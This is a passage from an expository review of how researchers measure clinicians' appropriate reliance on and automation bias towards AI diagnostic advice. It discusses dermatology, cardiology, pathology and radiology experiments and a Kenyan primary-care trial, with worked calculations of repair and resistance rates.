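When a clinician accepts wrong advice, she may have changed a right answer, or she may have been wrong already. Researchers distinguish these cases by asking for her answer before and after she sees the advice. Her first answer, the advice and her final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible cases. The last column gives the counts from *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, in which 223 dermatologists each judged 24 skin images, five of them with deliberately wrong advice.

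| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | What happened | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Right advice repaired an error | 139 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The clinician kept the error (under-reliance) | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The clinician resisted wrong advice | 487 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong advice misled the clinician (over-reliance) | 82 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | A shared error stood | 543 |
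| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The clinician escaped a shared error | 3 |
| Right | Right | Right | Nothing needed correcting | 2,847 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The clinician abandoned a right answer that the AI supported | 6 |

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define two rates from the top four rows, in which the first answer and the advice conflict:

- **Relative AI reliance**, or the repair rate, is the share of initial errors that the clinician corrects after receiving right advice. For the dermatologists it was 10%.
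- **Relative self-reliance**, or the resistance rate, is the share of initially right answers that the clinician keeps after receiving wrong advice. For the dermatologists it was 86%.

Researchers need both rates, because a clinician who ignored the AI completely would score 100% on resistance and 0% on repair, and one who always obeyed it would score the opposite. A high resistance rate can therefore reflect stubbornness. Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Those who received advice without explanations changed their minds for 30% of the right advice that contradicted them and 28% of the wrong advice, so they were barely distinguishing between the two. Schemmer and colleagues nevertheless read the 72% resistance rate as a sign that these participants could recognise wrong advice. Participants who also saw explanations changed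 their minds for 39% of the right advice and 31% of the wrong advice, which suggests some improvement, although the rise in the repair rate was only borderline significant.

The dermatologists switched slightly more often to wrong advice (14%) than to right advice (10%). The scoring may explain part of this. They answered on a slider from 0 (benign) to 100 (malignant), and any answer from 41 to 60 counted as wrong. When the lesion was malignant, a dermatologist who moved from 65 to 55 after wrong advice counted as misled, but one who moved twice as far, from 35 to 55, after right advice did not count as corrected.

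Without the first answer, the eight rows become four and an auditor can't calculate either rate. The dermatologists received wrong advice 1,115 times and ended with the right answer in 490 of those cases, a catch rate of 44%. In the other 625 cases, they had been wrong from the start 543 times, and the advice had changed a right answer only 82 times. An auditor who saw only the final answers might conclude that they gave in to the software more than half the time. Better training in diagnosis might prevent the 543 initial errors, while preventing the 82 switches to a wrong answer requires changing how the software presents advice or how clinicians check it.

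Routine records rarely contain the answer a clinician would have given before seeing the AI's advice. In a concurrent workflow she never gives one, and in a sequential workflow she may form an opinion without recording it. Researchers usually have to add a step in which she commits to an answer first. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) did this with teams of quiz players and compared each team's answers before and after AI suggestions. The extra step may itself make people think harder, so the results may not apply to clinicians who see the advice first. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Twenty used this kind of multi-step design, and 20 relied on novices, which leaves little evidence about experts.

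The measured rate of automation bias also depends on the denominator. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, report a 7% rate among 28 pathology experts. They counted the cases in which wrong advice overturned a right answer and divided by all AI-assisted assessments, including those in which the advice was right. The dermatologists' 82 cases are 14% of those in which wrong advice could have misled them, but 1.5% of all 5,352. The pathologists also gave their first answers at least two weeks before they saw the advice. Some would probably have changed their estimates anyway, and only a repeat reading without AI could show how many.

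Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether a clinician who gave the same answer before and after the advice was relying on the AI or on herself. These cases still matter for patient safety. The dermatologists shared 546 errors with the software, far more than the 82 they made by changing their answers to match its advice, and they corrected only three of the shared errors. Shared errors are the false confirmations that Pozzi and colleagues warn about. The quiz players did somewhat better and found the right answer in 5.5% of the cases where both they and the AI had been wrong, but they could discuss each question with teammates and saw suggestions from two AI systems.

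### Two standards of success

Researchers also have to decide what counts as success. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) offers two standards: the clinician and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the unaided clinician. A clinician can meet either standard without meeting the other.

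Suppose that a clinician working alone would be right in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and the AI in 900, and that their errors are unrelated. Both are right in 720 cases and both wrong in 20. In 80 cases only the clinician is right, and in 180 only the AI is. Suppose also that she resists 80% of the wrong advice that contradicts her and accepts a third of the right advice. These rates are close to the averages of 80% and 34% that Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found across ten sets of human decisions, four of them medical. If she never changes her mind when the AI agrees with her, as their model assumes, the team's total of right answers is:

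720 + (80% of 80) + (a third of 180) = 720 + 64 + 60 = 844

She does better with the AI than without it, but the AI alone would have been right in 900 cases. Now suppose the software deteriorates until it is right in only 600 cases, and she keeps responding to it in the same way. Both are right in 480 cases, only the clinician in 320, and only the AI in 120. The team's total is now 480 + 256 + 40 = 776.

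| AI alone | Clinician alone | Together | Better than the AI alone? | At least as good as the unaided clinician? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 800 | 844 | No | Yes |
| 600 | 800 | 776 | Yes | No |

In the second row, a hospital that compared its clinician only with the software would praise her for correcting so many of its errors, although her patients would be safer without the software. In the first row, she accepts 60 of the 180 useful corrections, but she would have to accept at least 117 for the team to beat the AI.

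Berger and colleagues also show that the best response bias depends on whether people or the software are more accurate. When the two are about equally accurate, people do best with no bias towards accepting or rejecting advice. When the software is more accurate, people do better by accepting more of its advice, even if they are poor at telling which advice is right. This is hard to reconcile with meaningful judgement, since a clinician could raise the team's accuracy by relying less on her own thinking.

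The dermatologists' results resemble the first row. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65% with advice that was right 79% of the time, so they did better than they had unaided but fell well short of the AI. Part of that gap exists because the scoring counted every undecided answer as an error. Schemmer and colleagues require the team to beat both the person and the AI, a stricter test than either standard alone, and their own participants did not meet it.

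The choice should depend on what the hospital would realistically do otherwise. If its clinicians now work without the tool, the hospital needs to know that adding it will not make them worse. If the tool could safely run without a reviewer, the hospital needs to know that the reviewer improves on it. Clinician A, with 18 errors against the AI's 50, clearly improves on the tool, and B does not. Without their first answers, the hospital cannot tell whether either clinician does better with the tool than without it. If B would have made 120 errors alone, the tool has still helped B's patients.

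### Trust, agreement and reading time

It is easy to ask clinicians how much they trust a tool, but their answers predict little about how they respond to its advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, trust accounted for 5.8% of the variation in how far dermatologists moved towards the advice. Dermatologists with more trust corrected more of their own errors, but they also rejected less of the wrong advice. Trust therefore seems to shift response bias, making clinicians more likely to accept advice whether it is right or wrong, so a higher trust score does not indicate better judgement.

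A questionnaire written for AI health advice does only moderately better. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, the trust score correlated at 0.35 with following the advice among 146 participants whose first decision differed from the AI's. That accounts for about 12% of the variation, and people can follow advice when they shouldn't. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier experiments, found 11 that measured attitudes to AI beforehand, but none tested whether those attitudes affected performance.

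Agreement rates have a different weakness, which is that people often agree with an AI that has not influenced them. In 2,986 of the dermatologists' cases, the advice and the final answer were both right, and in 95% of these the dermatologist had been right from the start. Any competent clinician will also agree more often with a more accurate tool, however carefully she checks it.

The comparison can reverse once researchers account for participants' first answers. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants who saw correct advice from the outset agreed with it more often than those who first decided alone. But many of those first decisions already matched the AI's, and once the researchers accounted for these matches, the group that decided first had the higher agreement. According to Raees and Papangelis, eight of their 22 experiments reported agreement rates and eight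 reported how often people switched their answers, but neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right.

A very short reading time can suggest that a clinician didn't check the recommendation, as with the draft signed after four seconds, but a long one is weak evidence that she did. She may have been interrupted, or may have spent ten minutes looking for reasons to believe the software. Researchers would learn more by comparing her reading times on right and wrong recommendations of similar length and difficulty. If she takes longer on the wrong ones, she has probably noticed something, but researchers still have to check whether she changed the decision.

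### When experts dispute the right answer

Every measure that scores decisions as right or wrong depends on someone knowing the right answer, and even a few mistakes in those reference answers can greatly distort the result. Suppose the experts who judge clinician A's 1,000 recommendations are wrong in a random 2% of cases. They will mark 19 of the 950 correct recommendations as errors and overlook one of the 50 real errors. A now appears to have faced 68 errors and caught about 35, so the measured catch rate drops from 72% to 52% although A did nothing differently. Most of the added misses are correct recommendations that A was right to accept.

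The best reference is a later finding that does not depend on opinion, such as a biopsy result. If there is none, several experts should judge each case independently, without seeing the AI's advice or the clinician's decision, since either could influence them. Reference diagnoses are less reliable when one person decides them. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, one physician settled all the reference diagnoses, though the researchers had also checked them against a textbook.

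Experts will still disagree about some cases. Researchers could calculate the main results from the cases on which the experts agree, and report the disputed ones separately. Dropping the disputed cases would make the clinicians' work look easier than it is. Researchers could also check whether the disagreement matters by recalculating the rates using each expert's answers in turn. If A still outperforms B with every expert's answers, the dispute does not affect the conclusion. For treatment decisions, the experts could agree on a set of acceptable options, so that a clinician who prefers one reasonable antibiotic to another does not count as rejecting correct advice.

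Numerical estimates raise a further problem, because someone has to decide how close an estimate must be to count as correct. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, a task on which experts vary widely. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the reference value, since one form of genetic testing needs at least that share. If the reference value was 26%, an estimate of 24% was wrong and one of 60% was right. This rule makes sense for deciding whether to run the test, but it is a poor measure of how carefully someone looked at the image. The study also reported how far each estimate was from the reference value, a measure that does not depend on the 25% threshold.

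Even when a case has no agreed answer, as with Dr Parker's patient with the blood clot, researchers can measure how strongly the AI's advice influenced the clinician. The weight of advice is the distance she moved towards the AI's answer, divided by the distance between her first answer and the AI's. If she first put a patient's risk at 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30%, the weight is 0.5. This doesn't show whether she was right to move. A researcher could learn more by changing one relevant fact, such as the patient's history of bleeding, while keeping the AI's advice the same. If her decision stays the same when a fact she calls important changes, she is probably following the advice instead of weighing it.

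## Experiments in which the AI is wrong

When researchers control the AI's advice, they know which recommendations are wrong and can count how many of the wrong ones clinicians reject. They can also compare tool designs by giving two groups the same cases with differently designed tools. These experiments are not fully realistic, because participants judge stored images, recordings or vignettes (written case descriptions), and no patient's care depends on their answers.

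### An AI that gets steadily worse

Schlicker and colleagues simulated an AI tool that starts out accurate and then fails. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with its help. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 experienced physicians. All of them first read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. But the researchers had edited its recommendations by hand so that it was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

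Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone would have done. In the other three blocks they did better than the AI but worse than participants who had not yet seen its advice.

Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, and there were only two possible answers, so the 58% is also the catch rate. Anyone who realised what was happening could have scored 100% by reversing the AI's answers. Afterwards, only six participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said so.

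Half of the participants worked under cognitive forcing, which meant they listened to the sound, classified it and rated their confidence before they saw the AI's recommendation. They could then revise their answer. The other half saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The researchers expected cognitive forcing to help participants override wrong advice, but it did not. In the last block, the cognitive forcing group scored 52%, about what a coin toss would achieve, and the other group scored 65%.

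The estimate of that gap is imprecise because each group had only 24 people. The reported averages and spreads give a 95% interval from about 2 points in favour of cognitive forcing to 27 points against it. So any benefit in that block was probably small, but the result doesn't establish that cognitive forcing does harm.

The forced group's first answers stayed about equally accurate across all four blocks, so these participants could still do the task. But their confidence in those answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who kept disagreeing with a supposedly 96% accurate system began to doubt themselves instead of the system. If so, asking clinicians for an independent opinion is not enough if they readily abandon it when the AI disagrees.

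The experiment has several weaknesses. Only the forced group gave unaided answers, so the comparison with unaided performance rests on 24 people. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction. This mismatch probably didn't make the sounds much harder to classify, because the forced group's first answers remained accurate, but it may have changed how participants treated the advice. Everyone also completed the blocks in the same order, so the effects of the AI's decline can't be separated from those of tiredness or practice.

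### The dispute over automation bias

Physicians can follow a language model's wrong advice even after studying the weaknesses of such models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, ordinary references or both. Half of the physicians received unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

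Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only three of the second group's six recommendations contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the other three vignettes, the loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course gave any protection.

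Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that it is the ordinary effect of misinformation. They argue that physicians would also do worse after hearing a wrong opinion from a colleague or reading a wrong textbook entry, so the result is not evidence of an effect specific to automation.

The trial cannot show which reading is correct because both groups received advice from an AI. The most useful addition would be a control group that receives the same wrong text, attributed to a human colleague. A group with no advice is also necessary, because correct advice may have helped the trial's control group score 85%. If so, part of the 14-point gap reflects the absence of that help rather than harm from wrong advice. The table shows two hypothetical results that would each produce the 14-point gap.

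| What physicians receive | Score if misinformation explains the harm | Score if the AI label adds to it |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, labelled as AI | 85% | 85% |
| No advice | 78% | 78% |
| Wrong advice, labelled as a colleague's | 71% | 76% |
| The same wrong advice, labelled as AI | 71% | 71% |

In both columns, wrong AI advice leaves physicians 7 points below their unaided score. In the middle column, wrong advice from a colleague also lowers the score by 7 points, which would support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. In the last column, wrong advice from a colleague lowers it by only 2 points, so the other 5 come from the physicians' belief that an AI produced the advice.

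Scores alone would not show how carefully physicians checked the advice, and automation bias is by definition a lack of scrutiny. Researchers would also need to record which parts of the case and which references physicians opened before they answered. If physicians checked less when they believed the advice came from an AI, that would be automation bias. If they checked just as much and were still misled, better checking habits would not solve the problem, and the hospital would need a more accurate tool or better ways to verify its output.

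An earlier mammography experiment raises the same difficulty. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

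Even inexperienced radiologists should score above 19.8% without advice, so the wrong advice probably lowered their accuracy rather than merely failing to help. This is good evidence that wrong advice can do serious harm, and that experience reduces the harm without removing it. But the radiologists never saw the same suggestions attributed to a colleague, so the result isn't evidence that they trusted the AI more than they would have trusted a person.

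Rodman and Zwaan also want researchers to evaluate language models differently, by testing whether clinicians reason better with the model than without it, according to *Human AI dyads need new evaluation models*, a summary of their 2026 article in *BMJ Quality & Safety*. This is one of the two standards of success already described, and it too requires a group with no advice. A good average result would not be enough for a hospital, because a tool that helps in 95 cases and misleads in five can pass this test while its reviewers miss all five errors.

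### Overturned answers under time pressure

The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI's own mistakes instead of planted errors. Participants estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, and in 7% of the AI-assisted assessments, wrong advice led them to abandon a right answer.

That figure corresponds to 38 harmful switches. Participants also made 29 helpful switches, in which right advice replaced a wrong answer, so switching to the AI's side of the 25% threshold lost them nine more right answers than it gained. Yet their estimates moved closer to the reference values on average, an improvement that scoring by the threshold can hide.

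Half of the assessments had a ten-second countdown. Harmful switches were equally common with and without it, at 19 each. The final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it, but there were too few harmful switches to compare their severity reliably. Across all the assessments, participants gave the AI's estimate more weight when they had less time. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

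A countdown only roughly imitates the pressure in a busy laboratory, which comes from the number of cases still waiting. A pathologist there could spend longer on one difficult image and less time on the next, but these participants could not.

### Patients' outcomes that contradict the AI

Clinicians might still correct a faulty tool if they noticed what happened to their patients afterwards. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictional patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well or equally badly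 in both groups.

In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of those labelled less sensitive. At the end they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The true value was 50 for both groups, so their estimate for the "less sensitive" patients was almost right, but they had withheld a useful drug from nearly half of those patients.

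In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so its true effectiveness was zero. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 respectively.

The physicians' decisions made the labels look more accurate than they were. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, a physician would have seen about 19 of 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover but only about 14 of 30 "less sensitive" ones, because fewer patients in the second group received the drug. To discover the error, the physician had to compare the two groups separately among treated and untreated patients. A hospital that relies on clinicians to notice a faulty score faces the same problem whenever the score also determines who gets treatment.

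Vinas and colleagues acknowledge a more charitable interpretation, that the physicians may have assumed the classification was sound. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these physicians knew nothing about the disease or the drug and weren't told whether the AI had passed any tests. This could justify their early decisions, but it is a less convincing explanation of their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

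It is unclear how much of the error depended on the AI. The same team had earlier found a similar pattern among members of the public, who saw patient classifications not explicitly attributed to an AI. That result somewhat supports the misinformation reading, but a proper test would randomly assign physicians to labels from an AI or from a human specialist. In the first experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI did not predict how often they gave the drug.

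### Confidence signals

One possible remedy is to tell clinicians when to be suspicious. In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group was offered the recommendations alone. The other group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, so that they would not expect perfection, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light colour for each case. The researchers obtained the rating and colour by averaging the ratings of three language models from other families.

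Physicians with the two additions scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain can't be compared directly with the 14 points lost in the earlier trial, because the trials used different models and physicians. The interval is also wide enough to include a benefit too small to matter. Since every physician in the second group saw both additions, it is unknown whether the benchmark figure contributed anything.

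The traffic light may also work better in the trial than in a hospital. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make the same errors. In ordinary use, several models may make the same mistake because they were trained on similar texts or received the same incomplete record. For example, if the summary of a patient's record omits a penicillin allergy, four models given that summary may all approve amoxicillin, which would produce a green light.

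A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean that physicians used more judgement. A physician who sees a red light might examine the case again and find the error, or she might reject whatever is red and accept whatever is green, relying on the light instead of the AI's advice. Researchers could distinguish these responses by including cases in which the light is wrong. A physician who is still assessing the case should catch at least some of the errors marked green and keep some of the good advice marked red.

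### Workflows in which the clinician and the AI compare answers

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate design, in which a version of GPT-4 was instructed to assess a case itself, compare its assessment with the clinician's and summarise where the two agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis. The clinician could then discuss the case with it. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six vignettes in an hour. For 27 physicians, the AI gave the first opinion. The other 43 answered first using ordinary references such as PubMed, then consulted the AI and could revise their answers.

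| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with ordinary references | 75% |
| AI gives the second opinion | 82% |
| AI gives the first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Clinicians using either workflow scored higher than those using ordinary references, but not higher than the AI alone. The 3-point difference between the workflows was not statistically significant, and Everett and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. On final diagnoses and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher.

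These results show that the design can help clinicians use a mostly accurate AI. They are much weaker evidence that it helps clinicians catch the AI's errors, because the researchers planted none. In the second-opinion group, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after clinicians consulted the AI and fell in 12, or 8% of the total. The score for ordinary references comes from the same group's first answers, so part of the improvement could come from considering the case a second time.

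The trial also showed how cognitive forcing can undermine itself. In the second-opinion workflow, clinicians pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers had told the AI to ignore those answers in its assessment, but it did not always do so. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of second-opinion cases, compared with 3% of first-opinion cases.

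A clinician who sees her own diagnosis in the AI's list may mistake this for independent support when the AI has partly copied it from her. If she was wrong, this falsely confirms her error. The simplest precaution is to have the AI complete its assessment before it receives hers. The researchers drew the sample after the trial, so this comparison is worth testing in a dedicated experiment.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*, also compared who answers first. Among its 153 primary care physicians, those who answered before seeing the AI and those who saw it from the start had similar final accuracy. Like the trials by Schlicker and colleagues and by Everett and colleagues, this study did not find that answering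 first made physicians' final answers more accurate overall. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing might still help preserve diagnostic skills, but their experiment did not test this.

### Explanations

Xu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether explanations help people use an AI's diagnosis. They compared four displays. One showed only the AI's prediction and confidence. The others added a heat map of the important parts of the image, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. Besides the physicians, they tested 623 members of the public, who had the easier task of telling melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole. The physicians had to name the disease in images of many skin conditions.

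Written explanations made the public follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 points with a written explanation and 8.6 points with the prediction alone. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with an explanation and 14.6 points without one. At these rates, written explanations give higher overall accuracy than the prediction alone if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, even though people catch fewer of its errors.

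The study gives only weak evidence that physicians resisted wrong advice. Their accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong, and Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's news report on the study, wrote that clinicians "caught AI errors". But physicians named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases without the AI, so they had few right answers to lose. The AI gave about 380 wrong predictions. If unaided accuracy was similar on those images, physicians would have diagnosed only about 44 of them correctly, spread across four displays. Accuracy would also have stayed the same if a physician replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's.

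The study's measure of deference has a related problem. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if all of their right answers came on images where the AI was also right. Each physician saw two or three images with wrong predictions. At an accuracy of 11.5%, nearly three in four physicians would get all of these wrong even if they ignored the AI. This may partly explain why "deferential" physicians had done worse before they saw the AI. By this measure, physicians were less deferential than 320 medical students given the same task. That is better evidence that expertise protects against deference, though differences in diagnostic skill could affect this comparison too.

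Physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a written explanation. News reports also stated that physicians did best without any explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant, as DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) correctly noted. The interval ran from a 21-point disadvantage for written explanations to a 4-point advantage. Written explanations did make physicians' confidence correspond more closely to whether they were right.

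Other studies of written explanations disagree. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer and colleagues (2026) tested several formats with radiologists. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by 7.2% compared with no explanation, and by 9.7% compared with a list of possible diagnoses. The team concluded that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, however, biased answers from language models greatly reduced the benefit to physicians, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not fix this.

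The format of an explanation may matter less than whether a clinician can use it to detect a mistake. A radiologist who reads that a diagnosis rests on a mass in the left lung can check the scan for that mass. The same kind of explanation is less useful to a physician who does not know enough about a rare blood disease to recognise a false step. Both results are consistent with this interpretation, but neither experiment set out to test it.

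Citations should make checking easier still, because clinicians can compare the answer with its source. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw a language model's answers with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then revise their own.

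Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Their repair rate was 64% and their resistance rate 65%. The dermatologists in the skin-image experiment described earlier had rates of 10% and 86%, so these physicians were much more willing to change their minds, in both directions. The results differed sharply depending on whether physicians thought that at least one passage supported the model's answer:

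| Physician's view of the passages | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supported the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians who saw support for the model's advice switched to right advice 12 percentage points more often than to wrong advice, compared with 26 points among those who saw none. Those who saw support were more willing to accept advice but less able to tell good advice from bad. Apparent support was still a useful clue, since the model was right on 93% of the questions where most physicians saw support and 66% of the others. The remaining errors are dangerous because they look as well supported as the right answers.

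Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug but lack the fact that would make the answer correct. A physician has to check the specific claim, not just the topic, to catch such an error. The software also highlighted relevant sentences, which made the passages quicker to read but may have drawn attention away from the rest of the text.

The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control which citations looked convincing. Physicians judged the passages after seeing the model's answer, so some may have decided to switch first and then judged the passages generously. Chanda and colleagues propose a better experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only match the topic, and include answers with no citations.

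### What vignettes cannot show

Participants in these experiments could not harm a patient or be sued for a mistake, so some may have tried less hard than they would at work. Others may have tried harder because they knew researchers would score their answers. Everett and colleagues reminded participants that the AI could make mistakes and told them to put quality before quantity. The clinicians spent more than ten minutes per case on average. A resident who must see 20 patients before noon may not have ten minutes for each, and nobody reminds her before each case that the software might be wrong.

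Fatigue is also largely missing from these experiments. The dermatology session by Chanda and colleagues lasted about half an hour, and participants in the heart-sound experiment could take a break after 20 recordings, so neither resembles the end of a night shift. Rosbach and colleagues showed that people rely more on the AI when a countdown limits their time, but a few minutes of time pressure cannot reproduce hours of interruptions and lost sleep.

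The AI error rates in these experiments are far higher than most hospitals would tolerate. Half of the recommendations were wrong in the heart-sound experiment, as were half of those shown to some or all participants in the two trials by Qazi and colleagues. In the mammography experiment, about a quarter were wrong. Researchers choose such rates because rare errors would leave them too few cases to count. But frequent errors give people more opportunity to become suspicious, while the automation complacency that AHRQ describes develops when a system seldom fails. Clinicians could therefore catch a smaller share of an accurate tool's errors than these experiments suggest.

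The experiments also end before habits can form. Dratsch and colleagues used ten correct suggestions to build trust, whereas a radiologist may see thousands of correct results from the same software before an important error. Long use could make her careless, or teach her where the software tends to fail. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study did not learn this from 60 outcomes, but they had no peers to compare notes with and no prior knowledge of the disease. Only studies that follow clinicians for months, including trials with real patients, can show which effect is stronger.

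Finally, a vignette gives every participant the same facts, whereas a physician at the bedside can ask another question, examine the patient again or order a test, any of which might expose a wrong recommendation. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that evaluations built around trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task often don't show when the AI is useful to clinicians. A physician might reject the AI's diagnosis but benefit from being reminded of another possibility, and a score for following or rejecting the advice would miss that benefit.

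Access to the patient can also make wrong advice more harmful. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians received AI suggestions while they were still talking to a simulated patient and forming their own ideas. A wrong suggestion can then influence which questions the physician asks. If the AI suggests a muscle strain and the physician therefore never asks about breathlessness, the record will lack the symptom that would have pointed to a blood clot, and even a careful review will not reveal the mistake.

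## Trials in live care

In a trial with real patients, clinicians work at their usual pace and their decisions have consequences. But researchers no longer choose when the AI is wrong, so they have to find its errors afterwards, and many trials do not look for them. Such a trial can show that patients did as well with a tool as without it, but not whether clinicians would have stopped its mistakes.

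### The Kenyan trial of AI Consult

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma. Penda's AI Consult tool uses the language model GPT-4o to check what the officer types into the patient's record. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool for about three months, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

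*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes software that gives officers advice without their having to ask. When an officer finishes a field such as the diagnosis and moves on, the software sends the record so far to the model, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that she can leave unopened. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before she can continue, though she does not have to follow the suggestion. Penda had first considered checking the record only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but in testing, officers had often explained the plan to the patient by then and found it awkward to take back.

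The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as the patient coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants made follow-up calls on days 3 and 14, and family physicians judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

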